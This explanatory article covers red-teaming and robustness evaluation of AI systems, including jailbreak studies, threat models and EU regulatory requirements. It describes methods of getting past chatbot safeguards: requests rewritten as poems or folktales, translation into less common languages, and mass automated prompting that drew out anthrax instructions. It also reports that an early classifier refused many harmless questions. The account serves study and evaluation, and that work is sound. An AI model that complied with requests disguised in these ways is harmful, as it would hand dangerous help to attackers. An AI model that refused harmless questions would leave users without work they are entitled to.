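# Red-teaming and robustness evaluation of AI systems before and after deployment

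## What are red-teaming and robustness evaluation?

Red-teaming an AI system means organising an attempt to make it fail, so that its failures can be found and dealt with. People, programs or both may make the attempt. Robustness evaluation measures how well a system keeps behaving acceptably when someone attacks it or the conditions around it change. Developers, governments and outside researchers use both methods on chatbots, software agents that act on a user's behalf, and older systems that sort images or predict who will repay a loan.

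Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a chatbot will usually decline if someone asks it outright how to break into a computer network. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots still refuse when the same request is written as a poem. They had a language model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from a public benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) in verse, then gave both versions, once each, to 25 models from nine developers. The models gave unsafe answers to 8.08% of the prose requests and 43.07% of the verse ones. Three of the 25 models, including the one that had written the verse, also judged the answers, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two of the three classified it that way. Five people checked a sample of 600 answers.

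Results varied widely around those averages. Switching from prose to verse raised the rate for DeepSeek's models from 9.90% to 72.04%, but for Anthropic's only from 2.11% to 5.24%, and one small Anthropic model resisted verse slightly better than prose. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures describe late 2025 rather than the models on sale now.

The experiment is still useful for pulling apart some things that people tend to run together. Capability is what a model can do at all: a model that gives correct instructions when asked in verse had the knowledge all along, and its refusal in prose was no sign of ignorance. Safety under ordinary use is how the model behaves when people ask for things in the plain way, and the 8% belongs there. Robustness is how much of that good behaviour is left under pressure. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*,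 turn the difference into a number, which they call the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate in ordinary use − safe-answer rate under attack

For the poems, that is 91.92% minus 56.93%, or about 35 percentage points. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, measured 39 models this way using jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as refusal training and filters. All 39 models scored worse under attack than in ordinary use.

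A model's capability explains little of its resistance to jailbreaks. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported for the UK government's AI Security Institute that scores on capability benchmarks account for under a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). A weak model can even appear robust. Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often refused harmful requests written as poems more reliably than larger models in the same family, and suggested that the smaller ones may not have understood the poems. They admit this is a guess, but if it is right, some of those refusals had nothing to do with safeguards. According to *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), a model that does follow the poem may understand the disguised request well enough to answer it without triggering its safety behaviour. The effect is not specific to verse, since folktales work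 slightly better.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from Prussian war games, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). In 1811 Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian official, built a table-top model of real terrain with blocks for troops. An umpire told each player only what a commander in the field would know. Reisswitz's son moved the game onto ordinary maps in 1824, and the chief of staff recommended it to the whole army.

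*Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) describes how the Prussian General Helmuth von Moltke took his student officers to a likely invasion route and asked each for a battle plan. The most junior spoke first, because nobody would contradict a senior officer who had already spoken. Moltke then split the group into two equal teams to fight out the agreed plan on a map, and had the local garrison march parts of it to check the timings. If the plan held up, it became the real one. Kaiser Wilhelm II later continued the outings but opened them by presenting his own plan as the perfect one. Everyone wanted to be on his team, and it always won, so the exercise no longer tested anything, even though it still used maps and an umpire.

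During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security. From the 1970s, "tiger teams" broke into government computers to find vulnerabilities, and in 1997 the National Security Agency played the part of hostile states in an exercise against the US military's own networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reports that the agency's red team, using off-the-shelf equipment, gained enough access to seriously degrade military command and control. The Defense Department set up its first joint cyber command in 1998.

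By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could get past machine-learning spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming from military and security practice to AI more broadly. The term remained specialist jargon until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, as Majumdar and colleagues note, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

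The term "red-teaming" is now popular, but its meaning remains unclear despite attempts by lawmakers and standards bodies to define it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the term fuzzy and adds that the practice also serves to reassure the public, governments and investors. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way to question whole plans, often before anyone had built anything, but has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. They want red teams to ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all.

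### Two kinds of robustness

Software that reads speed-limit signs through a car's camera can fail because an opponent has looked for a way to fool it, or because of conditions that nobody intended. The security company McAfee once made a Tesla misread a sign by sticking a strip of black tape on it. Snow that covers half a sign may also make the software fail.

Adversarial testing examines robustness against an opponent, and includes any test whose inputs someone has chosen to cause failure. Inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier are called adversarial examples. Robustness to changed conditions concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. A model that reads X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training images may do worse at another hospital with different scanners, even though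 no one is trying to make it fail.

Developers have traditionally reported average accuracy on held-out data. They set aside some of their data before training, then count how often the finished model gets those cases right. This tests the model on cases it has never seen, but it measures neither kind of robustness. Let x be an input, y the right answer, f the model, and D the source of both the training cases and the held-out ones.

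Average accuracy = the share of cases (x, y) from D for which f(x) = y

Accuracy after a shift = the share of cases (x, y) from some other source D′ for which f(x) = y

Accuracy under attack = the share of cases (x, y) from D for which f(x′) = y for *every* altered version x′ that the attacker is able to produce

A model's performance on D does not determine its performance on D′. If the held-out pictures contain no snow, a score of 99% on them doesn't show whether the camera can cope with snow. Robustness to attack is harder to measure by sampling because the model must be right on every altered input. If one altered sign in ten thousand fools the camera, accuracy on random samples of altered signs would average 99.99%, but an opponent who finds a sign that works can put it up at every junction.

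Chatbots have no single right answer y, but the same reasoning applies if "right" is replaced with "acceptable". The poems fall somewhere between the two kinds. Bisconti and colleagues chose verse hoping to get past refusals, as an attacker would, but they rewrote each request only once and tried it once. An attacker who kept rewriting could do at least as well, so if the judges' labels are about right, 43% is closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on the success rate against those models. Bisconti and colleagues attribute the poems' success to a distribution shift. They suspect that refusal training uses mostly prose, so verse moves the request outside what that training covered. An attacker can therefore cause a distribution shift deliberately, and a developer who tests only for innocent shifts will miss the ones an attacker would choose.

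### The attacker and the target

No system is robust against everything, so a result means little unless the tester says what the system was tested against. Security practitioners call this description a threat model. It covers who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes the threat model in its questions for anyone planning an exercise, along with what is being tested and what would count as success.

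The poetry experiment has an unusually clear threat model. The attacker wants harmful help, knows nothing about the model's internals, and can send only one text message through the normal interface, without tools. Real attackers are often more patient, and some have more money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably.

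The attacks that are possible depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker with the fullest access has the weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. They can calculate which change to an input will push the model towards the answer they want, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. Anyone can do this to an "open-weight" model, whose developer has published the weights for download. An attacker with less access may still see output scores, the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers, and can use them to tell whether even a failed attempt is getting closer. A text-only attacker sees only the model's reply. A model that resists text-only attackers may fail quickly against someone with the weights, so testing it against the former doesn't show that it can resist the latter.

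An evaluation needs to define its target as carefully as its attacker. A model is the trained network alone, but people use a system, which includes the model, the developer's standing instructions to it (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, any tools it can operate, and the staff who watch for abuse. Bisconti and colleagues tested models through their standard interfaces and say they did not assess the layers a company might add, which could weaken the effect or make it worse.

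Those layers can make a large difference. Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that run alongside the model to detect and block dangerous uses. A failed attack on Fable 5 may therefore be a success for the classifiers, and would be little evidence of how Mythos 5 would respond. Even a change of instructions can affect results. When Anthropic tested a later model, Mythos 5.1, on its claude.ai website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests.

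The timing of a test also matters. Deployment, meaning putting a system to use, tends to happen in stages. A developer's own staff may use a new model first, then a few selected customers, as with Mythos 5, and then everyone. "Pre-deployment testing" often means testing before that last stage, when the model may already have spent weeks writing code inside the company. Internal use has risks too, since an agent with access to a developer's systems can do damage there even if no outside customer is using it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 therefore covers monitoring during internal deployment as well as tests made for the model's release.

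### Verification, validation and maturity

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which gathers evidence that the system is fit for its intended use. Suppose a developer's specification requires a model to refuse each of the 1,200 requests from the poetry experiment when written in prose. A model that refuses all 1,200 passes verification. The developer would still need validation to assess whether the model is fit for public use, because some people write in verse and the specification covers only prose.

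Organisations differ a great deal in how well they validate AI systems, and this difference can be described as "validation maturity". The term has no agreed definition. As a working test, validation is mature to the extent that the tests could have produced unfavourable results, the testers were free to report what they found, the results informed a decision, and someone updates the evidence when the system changes.

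Moltke put able officers on both sides of his war games, so they could come out badly, whereas the kaiser's could not. An outsider who saw only the maps and the umpire would have had trouble telling the two apart. Testers also need freedom to report, because a tough test is worth little to outsiders if the client can withhold the result. The poetry experiment does well on both counts, since its researchers worked at a research lab and universities, not at any of the nine developers. The models were already available, so the results did not affect whether they were released. Goel and colleagues describe a way to use a test in a release decision, in which the organisation sets in advance the largest Resilience Gap it will accept for each type of harm and holds the product back if the gap is wider.

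They also call for new tests whenever the model is updated, its area of use changes or a new class of attack appears. Updates do not always improve a model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A company relying on test results from the previous model would not have known this.

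## What makes a test count as formal adversarial testing?

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which testers try to make the model fail. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

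The article doesn't specify what form adversarial testing must take. A company could hire specialists for a month or ask everyone in the office to spend an afternoon provoking the chatbot, and both would be adversarial testing. "Formal" must mean something more, but the official definitions only partly agree on what.

### Official definitions

The best-known American definition of AI red-teaming comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which described it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. The order said this was "most often" done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, so the definition required neither. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues still give a working definition in nearly the same words.

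The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has a narrower definition, written for computer security in general, which requires someone to play the attacker. Its catalogue of security controls, as Majumdar and colleagues quote it, describes exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems".

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a third view. *AI Red Teaming*, written for the agency by Spring and Bawa, defines red-teaming as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. Engineers use "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV, to make sure that software is fit for purpose. Spring and Bawa treat red-teaming as one part of TEVV for AI, which is itself one part of TEVV for software. They argue that the supposed peculiarities of AI are old problems.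 In the 1980s, for example, a software flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The flaw was hard to reproduce because it depended on operations happening in the wrong order. Software testers have dealt with such faults for decades, so Spring and Bawa see no need to start again for AI.

The same exercise can count as red-teaming under one of these definitions but not another. If a developer's own staff attack a new model, that is red-teaming under the 2023 order but not under CISA's definition, because no third party took part. An outside laboratory's check of the model's reliability might meet CISA's definition, but it would not meet NIST's if the laboratory didn't act as an attacker.

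European law is more specific, although most of the detail is outside the EU AI Act itself. According to *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, developers should evaluate a model, particularly before it first goes on the market, and the testing may be internal or independent "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, goes much further. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55 of the Act; otherwise, they must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

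The code accepts red-teaming as one of several methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Its requirements for evaluators are stricter. They need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and adequate access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need enough time, which means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Developers must also test how well their safeguards withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks.

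Independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer's own teams, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, such as one that has already gone through the full process. The second applies if the developer fails to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, the developer must treat their absence as a source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception gives developers a good deal of discretion, since they run the search themselves.

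The chairs who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the training threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updates it.

Companies that make "high-risk" AI, such as software for screening job applicants, have separate duties and more time to meet them. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Garrigues, nine days before the original deadline. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the same briefing.

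### Standards

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a "harmonised" European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament briefing lists one such standard for AI so far, on quality management, published in October 2026. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by then. A developer that follows the code of practice can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, but is not legally presumed to comply.

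The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are still writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Part 2, an overview published in November 2025, applies existing software-testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to decide which tests the system needs (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 3 covers verification and validation. Its first final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and a second was registered for approval on 6 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

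Part 7, on red-teaming, is meant to cover terminology, planning, execution and reporting for every type of AI system, but ISO/IEC (2025) lists it only as a project registered on 15 April 2025. A company that claims today to follow the ISO standard for AI red-teaming is therefore claiming to follow an unpublished document. Part 8, on judging the quality of systems that generate text, is supposed to build on part 7 and is at the same stage, though ISO/IEC notes that a working group has prepared a draft.

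ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has a standard on AI security called EN 304 223. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was intended to help ETSI create a global standard. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, developers must test a system's security before releasing it, and organisations that operate the system are expected to test it again before use. The tests should include misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. The standard also encourages independent testing, which HackerOne sells, so the company has an interest in emphasising this point.

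### Disagreements about scope

Researchers disagree about whether red-teaming must simulate an adversary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) calls adversary emulation the defining feature of red-teaming. On this view, testers should choose a realistic attacker and do what that attacker would do, including ignoring the model if there is an easier way in. The paper also notes that critics fault jailbreak research for overlooking other ways to get the same content, such as a web search.

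At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by the Georgetown University think tank CSET (2025), participants from academia, government and industry generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods. But some researchers and red-teamers disagree, because the practice now covers safety as well as security. Under the NIST definitions that Spring and Bawa cite, security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts, whereas safety means that the system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment. So a chatbot that encourages a sick person to stop taking their medication has failed on safety, even if no attacker was involved.

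Requiring a simulated attacker in every exercise therefore seems too strict. Testers need to be trying to cause a failure, but they can do that while playing an ordinary, confused user. The requirement makes sense when a company says that its product resists attack.

There is also confusion about whether measuring capability counts. CSET observes that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Suppose testers measure how much a model without safeguards helps a novice plan a cyberattack. The model has no refusals to overcome, so a helpful answer shows what safeguards will have to block, not that they failed. The European Commission's code includes tests of both capabilities and safeguards but keeps them separate, and developers must report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when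 testers fully elicit the model's abilities.

Majumdar and colleagues take the broadest view. They divide an AI system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and would have a red team challenge the decisions made at each one. They think the team should ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in the real world, a question that legal and management staff can help answer. They object to treating the exercise as a hunt for clever "gotcha" failures.

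Sinha and colleagues also want to test more than the model, but they would add only the software around it. CSET makes a similar point, using the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Testing the language model alone would miss failures that come from those connections.

Majumdar and colleagues are right that a bad plan can go undetected however much the model is tested. But unlike a critique of a plan, which produces objections, a test produces observed behaviour that somebody else can try to reproduce. Separate names for the two are useful, if only because a company could otherwise discuss its strategy in depth and report that it had red-teamed the product. Article 55 is even narrower, since it requires adversarial testing "of the model".

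### The charge of security theater

Loose definitions of red-teaming make it easy to claim credit for very little. Feffer and colleagues raised this worry in the title of their 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Security theater means measures that reassure people without protecting them. The paper surveyed red-teaming in industry and in the research literature, and found that exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. Their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies may be doing good work privately, but argued that policymakers and companies are wrong to offer red-teaming, as publicly defined, as an answer to every risk.

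In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should adopt the discipline of conventional cybersecurity. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when the two sides would normally agree on the scope and rules. The papers on conventional teams covered more of the usual stages, but none described an attack on an AI component. Companies may agree on a detailed scope without publishing it, but a stage missing from all 99 papers probably isn't routine.

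### Seven marks of a formal exercise

None of these sources provides a single test of formality, but we can infer one by combining them. Some of its criteria have firmer support than others.

| Mark | Support |
|---|---|
| Written scope and threat model | Sinha and colleagues recommend both. The European Commission's code requires risk scenarios, and testing that matches the skills of likely misusers. |
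| Rules of engagement | Sinha and colleagues recommend them. |
| Qualified testers | The code requires them. |
| Success criteria fixed beforehand | Mostly inference. The code requires criteria for acceptable risk, which is a related but broader matter. |
| Records that allow a repeat | Article 55 requires documentation, and the code requires reproducibility. |
| Findings that reach someone with authority | The code ties the decision to proceed to the assessment of risk. |
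| A retest after fixes | Majumdar and colleagues recommend it. The code requires another round of assessment if the risk was unacceptable. |

Rules of engagement are an agreement between the testers and the organisation hosting the exercise. They cover what the testers may attack, what is off limits, what legal protection the testers have and when they may publish. Legal protection matters because an honest tester may have to break a company's terms of use. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often give good-faith researchers no protection.

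Fixing success criteria before testing prevents a company from defining failure to suit its results. If testers collect 200 strange answers first, the company can choose a definition that excludes the embarrassing ones. The criteria in the European Commission's code concern whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, and a developer could satisfy them without defining a failed answer. Fixed criteria can miss problems that nobody anticipated, so the code also requires some open-ended testing. A sensible compromise is to score the results against the original criteria and report unexpected problems separately.

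Good records include more than the successful attacks. Developers following the code must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to show only its best results. Testers should also record the model version, its settings and the number of tries, since a model may answer the same question differently the next time.

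A well-documented finding can still fail to reach the people who could act on it. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let researchers extract training data from OpenAI's model. The researchers told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented this.

Even when a finding reaches the right person, the fix may not work. Majumdar and colleagues say red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track each problem, fix the ones that matter most and check that the fixes haven't caused new problems.

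The list omits independence because the official texts differ on whether it is required. CISA's definition requires a third party, the EU code usually requires both internal and external evaluators, and Recital 114 allows either internal or external testing. An internal exercise can be formal, but outsiders will have more reason to doubt its results.

### Four cases

The afternoon with pizza has none of the seven marks unless someone plans for them. It may still reveal serious failures, particularly if the staff know the product's customers well. But nobody has decided which attackers the staff represent, and a screenshot in a group chat is a poor record. The company could cheaply improve it by writing a one-page scope, logging every conversation and naming a manager who must respond to the findings. This would make it a modest formal exercise, provided that the staff are qualified to assess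 the risks being tested. Accountants, for example, are unlikely to notice that a model has given correct advice about a pathogen.

A fixed benchmark has nearly the opposite strengths. Suppose a developer runs the 1,200 harmful poems from the earlier experiment on its new model. The scoring rule already exists, the records are complete and retesting takes little effort. This is adversarial testing, and it can be formal if the developer states the threat model and acts on the result. It is a weak red-team exercise, though, because the poems don't change when the model refuses. Under the European Commission's code, developers can use automated tests as lighter checks during development, but the full assessment must also include open-ended testing.

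A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. When a company orders one for the website and servers around its chatbot, the test may well have all seven marks, since conventional security teams have had decades to develop them. But a report that nobody could break into the customer database is no evidence about whether the chatbot will help a user make a weapon. The EU AI Act lists cybersecurity and adversarial testing of the model as separate duties, so a penetration test of the servers can't replace adversarial testing of the model. Sinha and colleagues want teams that can attack both the model and the systems around it, because a real attacker wouldn't stick to one.

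The scoped external campaign comes closest to the full list. Suppose a developer hires six specialists for 20 business days, gives them one version of the model with its safeguards and one without, and agrees in writing on what they are looking for. The campaign can then meet the first five marks fairly easily, but the last two depend on the developer. If the contract ends when the specialists hand in their report, and the developer never considered changing the launch date, it has paid for a formal test and ignored the results. An outsider should ask what changed because of the campaign, and whether anyone tried the successful attacks again afterwards.

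### Why a clean result proves less than a failure

A single transcript can show that a safeguard fails. If the model gave help that the judge correctly called harmful, the weakness exists, however many other requests the model refused. Determining how common or serious the weakness is takes further work.

If a model refuses a thousand requests, we know only that those thousand failed. The claim that no request would succeed covers every message anyone could write, in every language and after any amount of earlier conversation. CSET therefore describes red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. It warns that when a company promises to red-team a model "for safety", people often take this as a promise that the model will be safe.

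Statistics can help with ordinary use. Suppose testers draw n requests at random from those that real users send, and the model handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a test of n requests produces no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/n, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a service that answers ten million requests a day.

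As with the altered road signs, even this limited assurance disappears when an attacker chooses the inputs. Spring and Bawa give the example of a flaw in the popular web server NGINX, disclosed in 2021, that could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of input. Random testing could easily have missed it. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can settle interesting questions about the behaviour of every possible program. People can still prove things about particular programs, but they need a precise statement of what the program must never do, and "never gives harmful help" is not precise enough.

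A clean result is still some evidence that a model has no serious weakness, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator believes before testing that there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness. If the weakness exists, an afternoon of staff prompting would find it 20% of the time, and a month-long expert campaign would find it 90% of the time. The estimated chance of a weakness falls only to about 44% if the afternoon of prompting finds nothing, but to about 9% if the campaign finds nothing.

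In practice nobody knows the 20% or the 90%, so it is worth looking at how the testers worked as well as what they found. CSET suggests that tests of safeguards include a version of the model without them, so that testers can compare the two. This also provides a check on the testers, because if they can't get dangerous help from the unguarded version, their failure to get it from the guarded version is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

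## How do people plan and run a red-team exercise?

Whether a red team finds a weakness depends heavily on what the organisers decide before testing starts. They choose which harms to look for, which attacker to imitate, what to attack and whom to recruit. They then brief the testers, record the attempts, rate the findings, fix what they can and attack again.

### Choosing the harms and the attacker

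Microsoft's red team starts by considering what a system can do and where people will use it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same model poses different risks as a creative-writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patients' records. A small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need to be tested with encoded requests.

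The alternative is a standard list of harms, which makes it easier to compare products and to repeat the exercise next year. But a developer's own list tends to be limited to harms the developer has already thought of. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the criticism that in-house teams prefer their company's categories of harm to those that users might name. Members of these teams may also be too alike and know too much about the system they are testing. General lists can also be hard to apply to a particular product. In one public exercise, participants tried to make a film and TV guide reveal spoilers, a real failure for that product but one unlikely to appear on a list of catastrophic risks.

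Once the organisers have chosen a harm to test for, they need a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing it into detailed scenarios that describe the weaknesses an attacker exploits, the techniques they use, the stages of the attack and its likely impact.

These details affect what counts as a useful finding. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, a model family released in 2026, OpenAI assumes that making a biological weapon would take repeated, tailored help with laboratory problems, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Finding a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon become a lot of work for the attacker. OpenAI therefore asked its outside testers to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one.

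That reasoning is sound for long projects, but it doesn't apply to every harm. A single chatbot answer that encourages a suicidal user to act may be enough to cause harm, and a red team that discarded one-off failures would miss it.

### Deciding what to attack and how much to reveal

Testing the model alone is simpler, and the results may be useful to everyone who builds on it. Testing the whole product takes longer but can reveal faults outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing AI application with an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. They also found that simple attacks often work well, so a team that tries only sophisticated ones may miss what a real attacker would do.

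Organisers must also decide how much access to give the testers. Ordinary customer access makes the test realistic, but deeper access saves time because testers can see which part of the defence stopped them. OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse to test, along with models that had certain guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately. During the tests of GPT-5.6, AISI and four private firms could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and watch in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

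According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the family, withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. Claude Fable 5 also held, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The different results for GPT-5.6 may be partly due to access, since AISI could see inside the safeguards. OpenAI had also patched the jailbreaks AISI reported by the time the model launched. Both results can be right, but quoting only one would give a misleading picture of GPT-5.6.

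### Crowds

Members of the public add variety and may notice failures that specialists don't look for. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to talk Anthropic's early models into bad behaviour. The workers made 38,961 attempts, ranging from eliciting offensive jokes to getting help with crimes. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while plain language models did not. However, about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the sample was less varied than the number of workers suggests.

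The 2023 DEF CON exercise involved many more people but gave each of them less time. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run it, reported in *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024) that 2,244 people attacked eight models in 50-minute sessions. They succeeded in about 15% of more than 17,000 conversations. The models are long out of date, and the success rate combines results from easy and hard tasks, so the exercise is now mostly of interest for showing that thousands of strangers can produce usable records.

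In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence worked with NIST on a virtual exercise to find skilled testers, open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. Besides attacking the film guide, they tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner and nonsensical itineraries from a travel assistant. The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference, where two teams attacked office software from four companies. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises can work in most countries that develop AI. Their account covers design and recruitment but gives no failure rates, so it is better evidence that governments can organise public exercises than that the public finds failures company teams miss.

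Language is the strongest reason to recruit testers widely. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated harmful English requests. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the English versions, but an attacker who could try several less common languages, such as Zulu, succeeded with 79%. An English-only exercise would have missed this weakness. Developers have had three years to fix it, but testing in English still can't show whether they have. Translating English prompts isn't enough either, because an insult or a stereotype may make sense only locally. In late 2024, Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on cultural bias with partners from nine countries, each testing in its own language.

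### Subject experts and government institutes

Experts can judge whether an answer would help someone do harm, and they can spend longer on a difficult target. AISI has about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused when they asked in various ways, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

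UK AISI records how much expert time it takes to develop a universal jailbreak. The table combines figures from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and a talk by Davies, who leads the institute's red team. Neither source names the models.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
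| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Testers broke the older model with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent one for the newer model. Both accounts attribute this progress to companies' investment in safeguards. The progress is uneven, so a company can truthfully say that its chatbot takes a specialist five hours to break, even while people on social media break it in minutes by asking for something else.

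Davies calls time a rough metric. It depends on the skill of one team, and an attack that took seven hours to develop may take seconds to copy. The team has also become more sophisticated, so the same number of hours may represent a stronger defence now than in 2023. Another limitation is that the figures measure whether the model complies, and UK AISI warns that a compliant answer may be wrong, or useless to a novice.

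The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, which a company's own staff might have been reluctant to announce. However, the institute has no regulatory power and receives no information about how developers train their models, according to The New York Times, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

### Paid bounties

A bounty pays outsiders for proof of a particular kind of failure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of attacks on a model protected by Anthropic's classifiers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten, but that version of the system refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

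Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer of them and opened it to the public in February 2025. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get through eight levels, each with its own question about chemical weapons. Four people got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The system withstood the first round, but so would a model that refuses nearly everything. The second round was a better test of a usable product, and participants broke that product within a week. Even so, most participants failed, and thousands of hours of attempts produced very few complete successes, so the classifiers evidently made the attack much harder than against the model alone.

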